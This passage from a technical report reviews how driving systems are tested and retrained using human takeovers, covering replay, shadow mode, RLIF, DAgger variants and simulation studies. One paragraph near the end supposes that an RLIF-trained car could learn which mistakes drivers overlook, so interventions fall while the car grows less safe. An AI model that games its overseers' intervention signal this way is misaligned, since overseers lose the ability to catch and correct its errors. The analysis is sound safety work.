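Counterfactual replay addresses the missing outcomes directly by rebuilding a recorded takeover in simulation and letting the system continue. The best-known early example is Waymo's *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, plus 65,000 driverless miles.

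For each disengagement, they gave the simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration at that moment, along with its sensor recordings, and ran the software version that had been on the car. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and checked again.

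The count of 47 contacts included trivial ones, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Eighteen were real and 29 were simulated, though two of the simulated ones were more severe versions of real contacts. Of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle, five were simulated. A record of real contacts alone would have missed more than half of the total and most of the worst ones.

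More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. This is weaker evidence of competence than it sounds, because only a tiny fraction of the disengagements was related to safety. The simulations also ran for just a few seconds and tested only for contact, so a car that drove into an empty closed lane would have passed.

A replay can be misleading if other road users don't react to what the car does. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, without the takeover, the car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind hits it, because that vehicle only repeats its recorded movements. A real driver would probably have braked. *TreeIRL* (2025), which tested driving software in this kind of simulator, therefore treats collisions from behind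 as a sign of slow driving.

Replay can also err in the software's favor. If a road worker stepped back because the human driver slowed down and waved, the replayed worker will step back no matter how the software drives. Models of human reactions reduce both errors but add their own assumptions. Waymo's model gave one fixed response to each situation, whereas some real drivers would have been distracted by their phones.

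*DRARL* (2025), which builds simulations from disengagements, warns that software trained on replays can adapt to the one recorded trajectory of each road user and so become more dangerous. Takeovers, such as the thousands that Wang and Zhou analysed, are informative as a test set only if the software hasn't trained on them. Waymo used the 2019 software for its 2019 disengagements because later versions had already benefited from those cases.

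Newer simulators rebuild the scene from sensor recordings and render what the car's cameras would have recorded from positions it never reached. *Argus* (2026) notes that in one of them, AlpaSim, the scenes are faithful only near the recorded path, so the simulator keeps the car within 4 metres of it on either side, about the width of a motorway lane. A car that follows the wrong side of the cones could reach that limit just as the behaviour being tested begins. An early takeover makes this more likely because the human's path diverges from the system's sooner.

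In the AlpaSim challenge track that *Lao Siji* (2026) used, other road users still repeat their recorded movements. *AETHER* (2026) adds traffic, pedestrians and riders that react, and it defines a "trust region" for views away from the recorded path. *Dash2Sim* (2026) rebuilds roadworks from dashcam videos, with their cones and signs, and combines them with reactive traffic. Such simulations could be especially useful for a company whose cars have rarely driven through roadworks unaided.

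Another approach is to have a generative model, known as a world model, produce video of what would have followed a different action. Waymo (2026) describes using one to check whether its software could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. But a plausible video may not show what would have happened on that occasion. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) give the example of a red car that pulled out of a side street. When they asked a model to show what would have happened if the car carrying the camera had accelerated, the red car vanished from the video.

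Researchers built 186 test cases in a simulator, where they could rerun the same events with a different action and so knew the right answer. On a scale where 0 means the event is missing and 1 means it appears as it should, two publicly available world models (neither of them Waymo's) scored 0.38 and 0.31 when given only the footage from before the change of action. When the researchers also supplied the footage from afterwards, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Developers who replay a takeover should therefore include the footage from after the human took the wheel, since it may show the hazard that the driver saw coming. The tests covered only one second of driving, and the other road users followed a script.

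### Shadow running

In shadow running, a human drives while the software computes what it would have done, without controlling the car. Tesla calls this "shadow mode". Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* (2019) describes it as comparing the software's choice with the driver's. Tesla said in a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars collected such data.

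The method is safe and works in the situations where people take over. If a driver takes the wheel at every set of roadworks, the software can still work out what it would have done at each one, and the developer can look for places where this differs from what the driver did.

The software's plan can differ from the human's and still be good. It may take another good route past the cones or leave a larger gap. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from recorded driving with results from simulators in which the software controlled the car. Among seven driving systems, the distance between the planned path and the human's path did not reliably predict how well a system drove (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect prediction). A score based on collisions, staying on the road and making progress was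 a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. However, it ranked one very cautious system third, while the same system came fifth in the simulator, where it lost points for being slow. Developers who run software in shadow should therefore check whether its plan is safe and makes progress, instead of just measuring how far it departs from the human's.

The test has a larger weakness, even when the software scores well. The human keeps steering, so the software makes each new plan from a position that the human has reached. Each plan might steer slightly too far left, but the car never drifts left. The test therefore leaves out the situations that the software's errors would lead to, as does the training data.

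In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can hide by testing driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four models planned the turn successfully in 86–95% of cases when they started from moments in recorded human drives. When the same models had to drive turns themselves in simulators rebuilt from real recordings, they passed only 9–68%, depending on the model and simulator, even though the pass mark was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100% of the simulated turns, so the turns were not especially hard.

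Inside junctions, one model's plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2–3% of video frames when it planned from the human's positions, and in 12% when it planned from its own. A small error in the car's heading could be enough to cause a failure. Gao and colleagues tested three models on turns they normally passed, but rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. When the rotation was towards a model's weaker side, the model failed between about a fifth and a third of the turns. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect.

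The cameras were simulated, and most models did best on the simulator their developers had used, so the exact figures may not hold on real roads. Still, a car that scores 90% in shadow mode at roadworks might do far worse when it drives through them. Developers can make shadow running more useful by using it to choose cases for replay, starting a simulation at each serious disagreement and at some agreements.

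Letting the software drive also reveals its driving style. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two systems in simulated motorway roadworks. Their overall scores were almost the same, but one got further along its routes by driving more aggressively, while the other broke fewer rules. A comparison with recorded driving could not have revealed this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

### Searching for failures

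Replay and shadow running cover only situations that the fleet has encountered. Developers can also create situations in simulation, but if dangerous events are as rare there as on the road, most of the computing time is used for simulating uneventful driving.

Accelerated testing makes the rare events common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters on real roads, and the simulator makes it happen once in 10. Each simulated cut-in then counts for a thousandth of an encounter. If 1,000 simulated encounters include 100 cut-ins and five crashes, the estimated crash rate is

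5 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 5 in a million encounters

Without acceleration, the developer would have needed about a million encounters to see 100 cut-ins. Acceleration uses importance weighting again, but it works here because the testers set the probabilities themselves and can make sure nothing relevant has a probability of zero.

The hard part is knowing which events to make common. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to challenge the car under test. They used dense reinforcement learning, which removes uneventful moments from the training data so that training concentrates on the dangerous ones. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) develops the technique further. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*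 (2022) uses reinforcement learning to estimate how often rare failures occur in systems that make many decisions in a row.

For takeovers, developers would want tests that often include both the situations where people usually step in and the trouble that follows if nobody does. A simulation could start with the car already half a metre off-centre among the cones. This would measure how well the car recovers. Converting the failure rate into a real-world rate would also require knowing how often the car would get into that position if nobody intervened, which the recordings don't show.

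Some searches aim to find failures without estimating their frequency. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) starts from real crashes, puts the automated car in place of one of the vehicles, and grades each test by how close the car came to a collision. Near-crashes show roughly where the car's abilities end. But the number of failures a search finds, even if it is zero, doesn't show how safe the car is, because it depends on where and how hard the testers looked.

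Developers can use closed courses to test how a car performs without human help. The developer sets up foam cones and dummies, tells remote staff not to answer, and instructs the test driver to step in only to prevent harm. This is expensive, and a few hundred trials can't cover everything that happens on public roads. But the trials show what the car does when help doesn't come, using real sensors and brakes, so the developer doesn't have to rely on a simulator's predictions. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo uses closed courses to check the assumptions in its simulations, and considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient by itself.

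### Can the system tell when it is out of its depth?

A system that could detect its own gaps would need much less of this testing. Developers often measure a policy's uncertainty by training several copies of it and seeing how much they disagree. The copies often make different choices in unfamiliar situations, so a developer can have the system ask for help when disagreement passes a threshold.

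Choosing the threshold is difficult. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) points out that an earlier method, which predicts how far a robot's action will differ from an expert's, ignores the policy's uncertainty. A single threshold can therefore be too cautious where uncertainty is low and too permissive where it is high. Their method trains a second network to distinguish the robot's behaviour from an expert's. When several actions in a row look unlike the expert's, the robot stops and a human says whether it was about to fail. A false alarm raises the number of consecutive actions needed to stop the robot, and a missed failure lowers it.

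This works for a robot arm that can safely pause, but not for a car at motorway speed. It also depends on the human's forecast being accurate. If the human agrees that the robot was about to fail, they take over, and nobody finds out whether the robot would have succeeded. An overseer who underestimates the robot would therefore leave false alarms uncorrected.

There is little direct evidence on whether a system's confidence estimates are accurate in states it has rarely controlled, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Copies trained on the same takeover recordings share the same gaps, so they can agree with one another and all be wrong. Developers can check the estimates only against the results of encounters the system handled unaided, and there are few of these. If a system is 99% confident at each of eight junctions and gets through them all, its confidence could still be far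 too high, because a system that fails at one junction in five would get through all eight 17% of the time.

Low confidence is a good reason to test a situation. Waymo's car in Austin, for example, had appropriately low confidence about the school bus. But a car that fails to recognise roadworks will not register any uncertainty about them, so high confidence is a poor reason to skip testing.

### A worked audit

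Suppose the developer of the hypothetical fleet wants to know whether its cars can handle junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. The cars encountered 400 such junctions in a year (all numbers here are invented). Humans took over or gave remote advice at 392, and the cars handled the other eight without a mistake.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Unaided encounters | 8, with no failures |
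| Shadow running at the other 392 | In 40, the software would have driven against the officer's signal |
| Replay of the same 392 | 300 successes, 52 failures, 40 unclear |
| Closed course, no help | 15 failures in 100 trials |
| Closed-course failures where the car was too confident to ask for help | 9 of 15 |

The eight clean encounters are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%, or higher if humans left only the easiest junctions to the cars. Importance weighting does not help here, because no car ever drove against an officer's signal, so the weighted estimate would include no harm from doing so.

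Shadow running finds 40 wrong decisions. The replay confirms all of them and adds 12 cases in which the car set off correctly but then stopped in the middle of the junction, where the human driver didn't stop. Another 40 cases are unclear because the officer would probably have reacted to the car, for instance by holding up a hand, and the simulator can't predict how. The estimated failure rate over all 400 junctions is therefore between 13%, if none of the unclear cases would have been failures, and 23%, if all of them would have been.

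On the closed course, staff play the officers and respond to whatever the car does, which covers the cases the replay could not settle. The cars fail 15 of 100 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 9% to 24%. The two figures are comparable only if the trials reflect the mix of junctions on real roads, including those with bad light or officers whose gestures are unclear.

The developer then has ordinary drivers do the same 100 trials, and they fail two of them. The junctions are evidently not that hard for people, but only a training experiment could show whether practice would fix the cars' failures.

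The company should keep human help available at these junctions, and it can't rely on the cars to request it, because in nine of the 15 failures they would not have done so. After the next software update, it should repeat the replay with takeovers the new version hasn't trained on, and then return to the closed course. It would take about 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate had fallen below 1%.

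## How well can a system learn from the takeovers themselves?

A developer who finds a gap, such as the one at junctions where someone directs traffic by hand, already has some data for closing it, because each takeover recording shows what a person did where the system needed help. Researchers have developed several methods for learning from such corrections, most of which try to fix a weakness in an earlier method.

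### Asking the expert, then letting the expert drive

DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, deals with the mistakes that lead a copy into situations its expert never recorded:

1. Train a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
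4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train the policy again.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new policy.

If the car drifts half a metre towards the cones, the expert says it should steer back, and the next version of the policy learns to do so. DAgger can therefore supply the recovery data that early takeovers prevent. But someone has to let the car drift, which is dangerous on a road, though not in a simulator. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also notes that labelling is unnatural in fast tasks such as driving. The expert has to judge, without feeling the car respond, how far they would have turned the wheel.

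HG-DAgger, which Michael Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead lets the human watch the policy act, take over when it does something wrong, and later give control back. The human's actions while in control become new training data. People find this easier, and any car with driver assistance can collect such data. However, the human's timing now determines which states get a correct action, so if the human takes over early, the data still lacks examples of recovery.

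Luo and colleagues write that DAgger's guarantee against compounding errors also holds for HG-DAgger. But habitual takeovers don't meet the conditions of the original proof, as explained earlier.

### Learning more from each takeover

Takeovers are rare, so ordinary driving can outweigh them in the training data. Developers can compensate by giving takeovers more weight. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had about 3.1 million frames of ordinary expert driving in a simulator and collected about 50,000 frames from around takeovers in each round of training. They drew 20% of their training samples from the takeover frames, so each of these counted about 15 times as much as an ordinary frame in the first round. Larger shares gave worse results, and training on takeover frames alone gave the worst, apparently because the system got worse at the rest of driving.

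HG-DAgger also ignores the periods when nobody took over, but Spencer and colleagues' *Expert Intervention Learning* uses them. The method assumes that the system's actions are acceptable while the expert leaves it in control, but that the actions just before a takeover are not. While the expert is in control, it assumes that the expert's action is better than the alternatives. The learner then looks for action values that fit all three assumptions. In a driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert control.

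MILE, which Yigit Korkmaz and Erdem Bıyık published in 2025, also learns from periods without a takeover. It adds a model of how people decide when to intervene.

These inferences depend on the human paying attention. A driver who is looking at a phone doesn't take over either, so the learner may conclude that drifting towards the cones is acceptable. If a driver always takes the wheel at the first sign, the learner may make the opposite mistake and conclude that something was wrong with a good approach.

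### Using the takeover as a penalty

A system that copies corrections can inherit the human's faults. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this will learn to brake at the last moment, when it should have avoided the situation. Their method, RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), relies on people being better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it:

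1. Start with a policy and, if available, a few recordings.
2. Let the policy act while a human watches. The human may take over for a few steps and then give control back.
3. Give a reward of −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step.
4. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on all the data, including the human's actions, to get as few penalties as possible.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new policy.

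They tested this on simulated robots, with programs of varying skill as overseers. In the table, 100 is the score of a good reference policy.

| Task | Overseer's own score | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 90 | 88.5 | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| Walking on two legs | about 110 | 109.0 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| | about 20 | 102.9 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
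| Hopping on one leg | about 110 | 109.2 | 80.3 | 70.6 |
| | about 15 | 108.0 | 25.2 | 19.5 |

The copying methods did badly with bad overseers, while RLIF often far surpassed them. Copying could be just as effective as RLIF when the overseer was good. A version of HG-DAgger scored 112.7 when the best walking overseer took over at random on 85% of steps.

RLIF's success depended on when the overseers stepped in. They usually did so when their own action scored clearly higher than the learner's on a separate estimate of how well things were going. An overseer that walked very badly could therefore still judge walking well. When overseers stepped in at random instead, RLIF's average score on the pen task fell from 77.8 to 35.1.

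Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far RLIF can fall short of the best possible policy. Leaving out an error term, it is

shortfall ≤ the smaller of (best − judge) and (best − expert)

Here "best" is the value of the best policy, "expert" is the value of the overseer's own actions, and "judge" is the value of the policy the overseer has in mind when deciding whether to step in. DAgger's limit is best − expert. If the three values are 100, 40 and 90, RLIF falls short by at most 10 and DAgger by at most 60, plus the error term in each case. These are worst-case limits, so they don't prove that RLIF always does at least as well as DAgger.

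This method works poorly when takeovers are habitual. If a driver takes the wheel at every set of roadworks, the car gets the same penalty however it approaches them, so it learns nothing about how to drive there. It might learn to choose another road, like the car trained with Sarsa in the earlier example. An earlier navigation system by Gregory Kahn and colleagues was designed to do much the same. It predicted where a person would stop the robot and avoided those states.

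### Corrections on physical robots

Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF on a real robot arm, with a person correcting it through a 3D mouse. One task was to use camera images to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After six rounds of interaction, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation, the arm succeeded every time. The other task was to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and the arm succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

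These results show that a machine can learn a delicate skill from a modest number of human interventions. But a robot arm that fails to insert a peg can try again, so the human can safely wait to see what it does, while a driver beside a row of cones usually can't.

A system that learns from takeovers can also end up responding better than the human did. In real-world navigation tests, *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) had an expert take over when necessary. When another vehicle cut in from the side, the expert typically stopped abruptly. Over nine cycles of driving and retraining, the system gradually found a path behind the other vehicle, which reduced unnecessary stopping.

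### Eleven thousand takeovers from production cars

*Improving While Deployed* offers the most direct evidence from production cars. Its software controlled the cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai while drivers or safety testers supervised. Each takeover triggered a recording of the 30 seconds before it and the 30 seconds after. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 takeovers. Most concerned navigation (35.8%), lane changes (33.5%) or avoiding obstacles (22.3%).

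The software proposes 32 possible paths for the next six seconds, picks one, and repeats this ten times a second. To improve it, the researchers first generated alternatives to what the car had done before each takeover. They shifted the human's correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the largest shift makes the correction start about 35 metres sooner. They also added the software's 32 plans and three random variations of each.

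They then trained a second network, the scorer, to rank these paths. For ordinary driving and for driving after a human had taken over, it learned to prefer paths close to the one the car followed. For the six seconds before a takeover, it learned to rate the car's actual path lower than the alternatives.

Finally, they retrained the driving software to copy the recordings, but in the six seconds before a takeover, they replaced the recorded path with the scorer's highest-rated one if that scored clearly higher. This happened in about 34% of cases. Everywhere else, the software copied what the car or the human had done.

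The test used scenes rebuilt from other takeovers, and the software drove throughout. The table gives the number of scenes in which it succeeded, calculated from the published percentages.

| Situation | Scenes | Original software | Direct copying | With the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Getting round an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
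| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

The new method gained 10.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for direct copying. The scenes and the car's sensors were the same in each test, so the difficulty of the situations can't fully explain the original failures. The software also improved from recordings of what people had done, without any further practice of its own.

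It still succeeded in only 51.02% of the scenes that involved getting round obstacles. Direct copying succeeded in one fewer of these scenes than the original software, and in five fewer of the cut-in scenes. These results are worrying for a company that simply adds takeovers to its training data, although the numbers are small.

Shifting the corrections in time by up to 1.5 seconds gave a success rate of about 76%, and adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to about 81%. Many drivers had probably started their corrections two seconds or more after the ideal moment. Removing the restrictions on replacement led the scorer to replace 78% of the recorded paths before takeovers, but success fell by about two percentage points.

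The retraining changed only the parts of the software that propose and choose paths, not the parts that process camera and laser data. A car that doesn't recognise a row of cones would be unlikely to learn to recognise one this way. The researchers plan to retrain the whole system.

### How other driving studies compare

*TakeAD* addresses a different weakness of copying, which is that it makes the right action more likely but does little to suppress the wrong one. It uses DAgger, then preference training, in which the software learns to favour the expert's action over its own. On 220 simulated routes, copying alone raised the success rate from 25.35% to 29.82%, preference training alone raised it to 33.18%, and the two together raised it to 34.88%. Repeating the process with fresh takeovers raised it to 40.83% after four rounds. Further rounds hardly helped, which the paper attributes to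 the underlying model, which could, for instance, detect traffic lights but not tell whether they were red or green.

*CoReVLA* (2025) also uses preference training, with takeovers by human drivers in an immersive simulator. But a recorded takeover is not always a good example to prefer. *Improving While Deployed* reports a success rate of about 76% using a scorer with paired preferences similar to *TakeAD*'s, five percentage points lower than with its own method.

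Gao and colleagues developed TakeVLA to make a car react before a takeover becomes necessary. Before choosing a path, their driving model writes a short description of what it should do and why. There is no expert action to copy in the second before a takeover, but the reason for the takeover is known afterwards. So they trained the model to write a warning in that second, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". They also let it practise in reconstructed takeover scenes.

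In the first round, takeover data alone raised the success rate from 64.84% to 68.52%, and all the additions raised it only to 68.81%. The additions mainly increased the car's safety margin. Its average time to collision rose from 7.23 seconds to 7.56 with takeover data alone, and to 8.16 with all the additions. After three rounds, the success rate reached 73.73%. As with *TakeAD*, much of the gain came from collecting new takeovers after each update.

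In *DTCCL*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied takeovers of self-driving buses on fixed routes. To remove needless takeovers, they replayed each one in simulation and kept the 756 cases in which the original software consistently failed. They then created safe variations of each case, such as a small change in the bus's position, and dangerous ones, such as a braking vehicle added in front. The software learned to represent the safe variations as similar to the original case and the dangerous ones as different, while it continued to copy the human corrections.

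In more than 2,500 simulated scenes from past disengagements, the bus's overall score rose from 44.56 to 69.66 out of 100, compared with 51.53 for direct copying. The new score is 56% higher than the original software's and 35% higher than direct copying's, although the paper's abstract gives the improvement as 48.6%. Most of the gain came from getting further along the route and keeping a longer time to collision. The collision score, where higher is better, rose only from 94.61 to 96.48. The training and test cases came from the same kind of bus service, so the software may also have benefited from learning particular junctions.

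| Study | Who took over | Original | Direct copying | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TakeAD* | A program | 25.35% | 29.82% | 40.83% |
| Gao and colleagues, TakeVLA | A program | 64.84% | 68.52% | 73.73% |
| Yang and colleagues, buses | Safety drivers | 44.56 (score) | 51.53 (score) | 69.66 (score) |
| *Improving While Deployed* | Drivers and safety testers | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

The tests differ too much to show which method is best. But direct copying helped in all four, by about four to seven points, and the more elaborate methods at least doubled that gain. Takeover recordings contain useful information, and a company that uses them only for direct copying wastes much of it.

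### What the recordings can't teach

Shifting a late correction earlier assumes that the same movement would have worked sooner, and sometimes it wouldn't. In two examples from *Improving While Deployed*, a right turn at night and a sharply curved ramp, some shifted paths left the road. The scorer can reject such paths, but it was trained on the same imperfect recordings.

Needless takeovers are hard to identify. The bus researchers' replay is a sensible filter, but if the simulation wrongly predicts that the bus would have coped, the case drops out of training. Without a filter, a car may learn to avoid manoeuvres that were fine. For example, if drivers often take over when the car moves out to pass a parked lorry, it may learn to wait behind parked lorries.

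Human actions can also be unsuitable for a machine to copy, because people react to things its sensors miss. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem with their automated expert, which had full information about the simulated traffic while the driving model had only a front camera. The model's average time to collision stopped improving after the first round, and they suggest this mismatch was the likely reason. More takeovers of the same kind probably wouldn't help, though better sensors might.

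A takeover ends the system's own attempt, so the recording doesn't show what would have happened if the system had continued. This is still the most serious limit. The alternative paths in *Improving While Deployed* don't show it either, because they are only proposals for the scorer to compare, and the traffic stays as it was recorded.

This limit matters most for habitual early takeovers. In the two simulated studies, the program often stepped in late. TakeVLA's expert, for example, took over when a collision was less than a second away at current speeds, so its recordings show how to escape from danger. But when a driver takes the wheel at the first roadworks sign, there is no mistake to correct, and shifting the takeover 2.5 seconds earlier only starts the human's ordinary driving sooner.

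### Skill without the human, or fewer takeovers?

All four driving studies let the software drive in simulation and measured how well it did, which is much better evidence than a fall in takeovers. Not every test separates the software's performance from the human's help. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a method that adjusts a driving policy during use and includes a mechanism that triggers takeovers. They also built a simulator dataset to evaluate driving systems that incorporate human actions. A good score for such a system may be partly due to the human's help.

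A system can keep improving after the number of takeovers levels off. In *TakeAD*, where every takeover lasted two seconds, takeover data fell from 8,596 samples in the first round to 6,106 in the second, then stayed close to 6,000, but the success rate kept rising until the fourth round. A company that tracked only the number of takeovers might have concluded that training had stopped working.

The opposite mistake, treating an error the driver missed as good driving, is more dangerous. RLIF rewards a system for not being interrupted, so a car trained this way on real roads could learn which mistakes drivers tend to miss. It might drive smoothly towards a closed lane because drivers are slower to intervene when the ride feels calm. Takeovers would then become rarer while the car became less safe, and exposing the problem would require a test without the driver.

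Even the unaided tests miss some failures. *Improving While Deployed* describes checks for valid plans and for collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs. A car that missed its turning without hitting anything might pass, although navigation was the most common reason for takeovers. The test scenes also came from past takeovers, with other traffic repeating its recorded movements. The tests show that the software got better at situations like the recorded ones, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do several seconds after a driver should have stepped in and didn't.

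## How can a system practise states that people normally take over?

A system has to carry out its own actions to learn what they lead to. This is safest in a simulation, and past takeovers can show which situations to simulate.

### Building practice scenes from takeovers

*DRARL* turns disengagements into practice in four steps:

1. Find the cause. For each road user near the car, a prediction model generates 1,000 positions where that road user might be a second later. The model has learned from the driving software's own past experience, so it predicts what the software is used to. If the road user's real position has a probability below 0.01%, the software was facing something unfamiliar.
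2. Discard the takeover if no road user did anything unfamiliar before it.
3. Build similar scenes. In some simulated runs, the road user repeats the recorded behaviour, such as dashing across a junction, and then reacts to the car. In others, it follows the recording only until the unusual behaviour begins and then does something else.
4. Train the software in these scenes by reinforcement learning.

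The researchers had records of 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Chinese cities. They rebuilt 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of an overtaking vehicle cutting in. They trained on about 5% of each kind and tested on all 200.

| Practice scenes | Rushing pedestrian or cyclist: passed / collided / stuck | Vehicle cutting in: passed / collided / stuck |
|---|---|---|
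| Exact replays | 55% / 45% / 0% | 58% / 42% / 0% |
| Varied, with the cause placed at a random moment | 49% / 12% / 39% | 50% / 35% / 15% |
| Varied, with the cause identified | 82% / 0% / 18% | 81% / 6% / 13% |

Identifying the cause made a large difference. The paper concludes that the method keeps the car from becoming overcautious, but the car still got stuck in more than one in eight cases, while it never got stuck after training on exact replays.

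The filter in step 2 correctly discarded 92.5% of 2,400 moments from ordinary driving that stood in for needless takeovers. At roadworks, however, it could discard the cases that matter most, because it checks only for unusual behaviour by other road users. In one test, which assumed that the car's sensors had missed rubbish on the road, the method ruled out the driving policy as the cause in 94.7% of cases, as intended. It would probably also discard a takeover that happened because the car had overlooked a row of cones, or one at the first warning sign, before anything unusual had happened.

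### Practising without waiting for a failure

*World Engine* (2026) finds hard scenes without relying on takeovers. The driving software plans a path through recorded traffic, and the researchers keep the scenes where that path would hit something or leave the road. A recording of a person driving smoothly through roadworks can therefore show that the software would have failed there.

The researchers rebuild each scene in three dimensions so the simulator can render camera images from positions the real car never reached. A second model varies how the surrounding traffic behaves. The software then practises by reinforcement learning, with rewards for safety, comfort and progress.

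They tested this on 288 rare, dangerous scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of driving recordings. A run succeeded if the car went four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Further training | Success in rare scenes | Progress in rare scenes | Score in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.66% | 46.71 | 85.64 |
| Recordings of ordinary scenes | 69.63% | 51.02 | 87.69 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 73.35% | 51.86 | 88.51 |
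| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.20% | 32.49 | 82.61 |
| Driving in rare scenes, without the traffic model | 77.96% | 56.74 | 88.53 |
| Driving in rare scenes, with the traffic model | 88.89% | 47.66 | 88.95 |

The software's success rate rose when it trained by driving in rare scenes, but not when it trained on recordings of them. The test scenes were the same each time, so this suggests that lack of practice was part of the problem. Much of the gain came from varied traffic, though, so the software needed that variety as well as the chance to drive.

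*CoReVLA* has a person take over from the driving model in simulation. The model first drives alone in virtual traffic. If it crashes or gets stuck, the researchers replay the scene with a person in a virtual-reality headset, who takes over when the situation becomes dangerous. The person can wait until then because nobody can get hurt. The researchers then train the model to favour what the person did.

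The model's success rate rose from 20% to 50%, but on only ten test routes, so it completed five instead of two. The paper also reports a lead of 15 percentage points over the best rival, but that rival's score comes from a different set of routes. In a more encouraging example, after a driver had slowed down beside roadside bushes that hid a pedestrian, the model also slowed down in another simulator, where a stopped car hid a pedestrian.

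### Does simulated practice carry over to the road?

Unlike *CoReVLA* and *DRARL*, *World Engine* reports road tests of the retrained software. It used a Huawei driving system installed in more than a million vehicles. The researchers trained a base model on about 80,000 hours of driving, then gave it simulated practice. In tests on the car's own computer with simulated sensor data, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5%, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare scenes by 15.8%.

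They then drove about 200 km in Shanghai with each version. The retrained model needed no safety-critical interventions, while the base model needed one, when it failed to respond to a car merging into its lane.

This is weak evidence of improvement. If the base model needs an intervention every 200 km on average, it would have about a 37% chance of finishing a 200 km test without one. Even if that rate were known exactly, the retrained model would have to drive about 600 km without an intervention to show convincingly that it was better. The road test does show that the retrained software can drive a real car without obvious new problems.

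Simulated practice is also limited by the quality of the simulator. *World Engine*'s images get worse when the car strays far from the recorded path, which is where downstream states tend to be. Its traffic model simulates pedestrians and cyclists poorly, and its search can't find a kind of danger that the fleet has never recorded. Waymo hopes to cover such dangers with a world model trained on a huge range of general video.

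World models can also fail to simulate the crashes that takeovers prevent. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts early, so nearly every dangerous moment in the usual datasets ends safely. The researchers gave two existing world models a camera image from half a second before each of 100 real collisions, along with the path the car had taken. One model generated a collision in only 9% of cases and the other in only 12%. In the rest, the car sometimes stopped despite its instructions, or the other vehicle sped away or vanished. A system that practised in such a simulator could learn that dangerous driving has no consequences.

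The researchers trained another model on accident videos and ordinary driving, and it generated the collision in 86% of cases. It also wrongly generated collisions for 8% of harmless clips from the same accident collection, compared with 2% for each of the older models.

They then tested the new model on camera images from a real van, which a person drove slowly along a controlled route while a dummy on a cart crossed in front. The new model rated braking above driving on at all 30 moments tested after the dummy had started to cross, while one of the older models did so at only 30% of them. The new model also chose to brake needlessly at three of the 30 moments tested before the crossing. This suggests that its predictions carry over to real images, but the model never controlled the van.

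### Disturbing the expert on purpose

Developers can also record recoveries without letting the system drive. *DART*, a 2017 article for general readers by Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, describes an early case of covariate shift. ALVINN, a car from the late 1980s, learned to steer by copying a human, but when it drifted to the side of the road, it couldn't steer back.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) add small random disturbances to the expert's controls, which the expert has to correct, so the recorded demonstrations include those corrections. They first train a model to imitate the expert from a few undisturbed demonstrations, measure how far its actions differ from the expert's, and base the disturbances on those differences.

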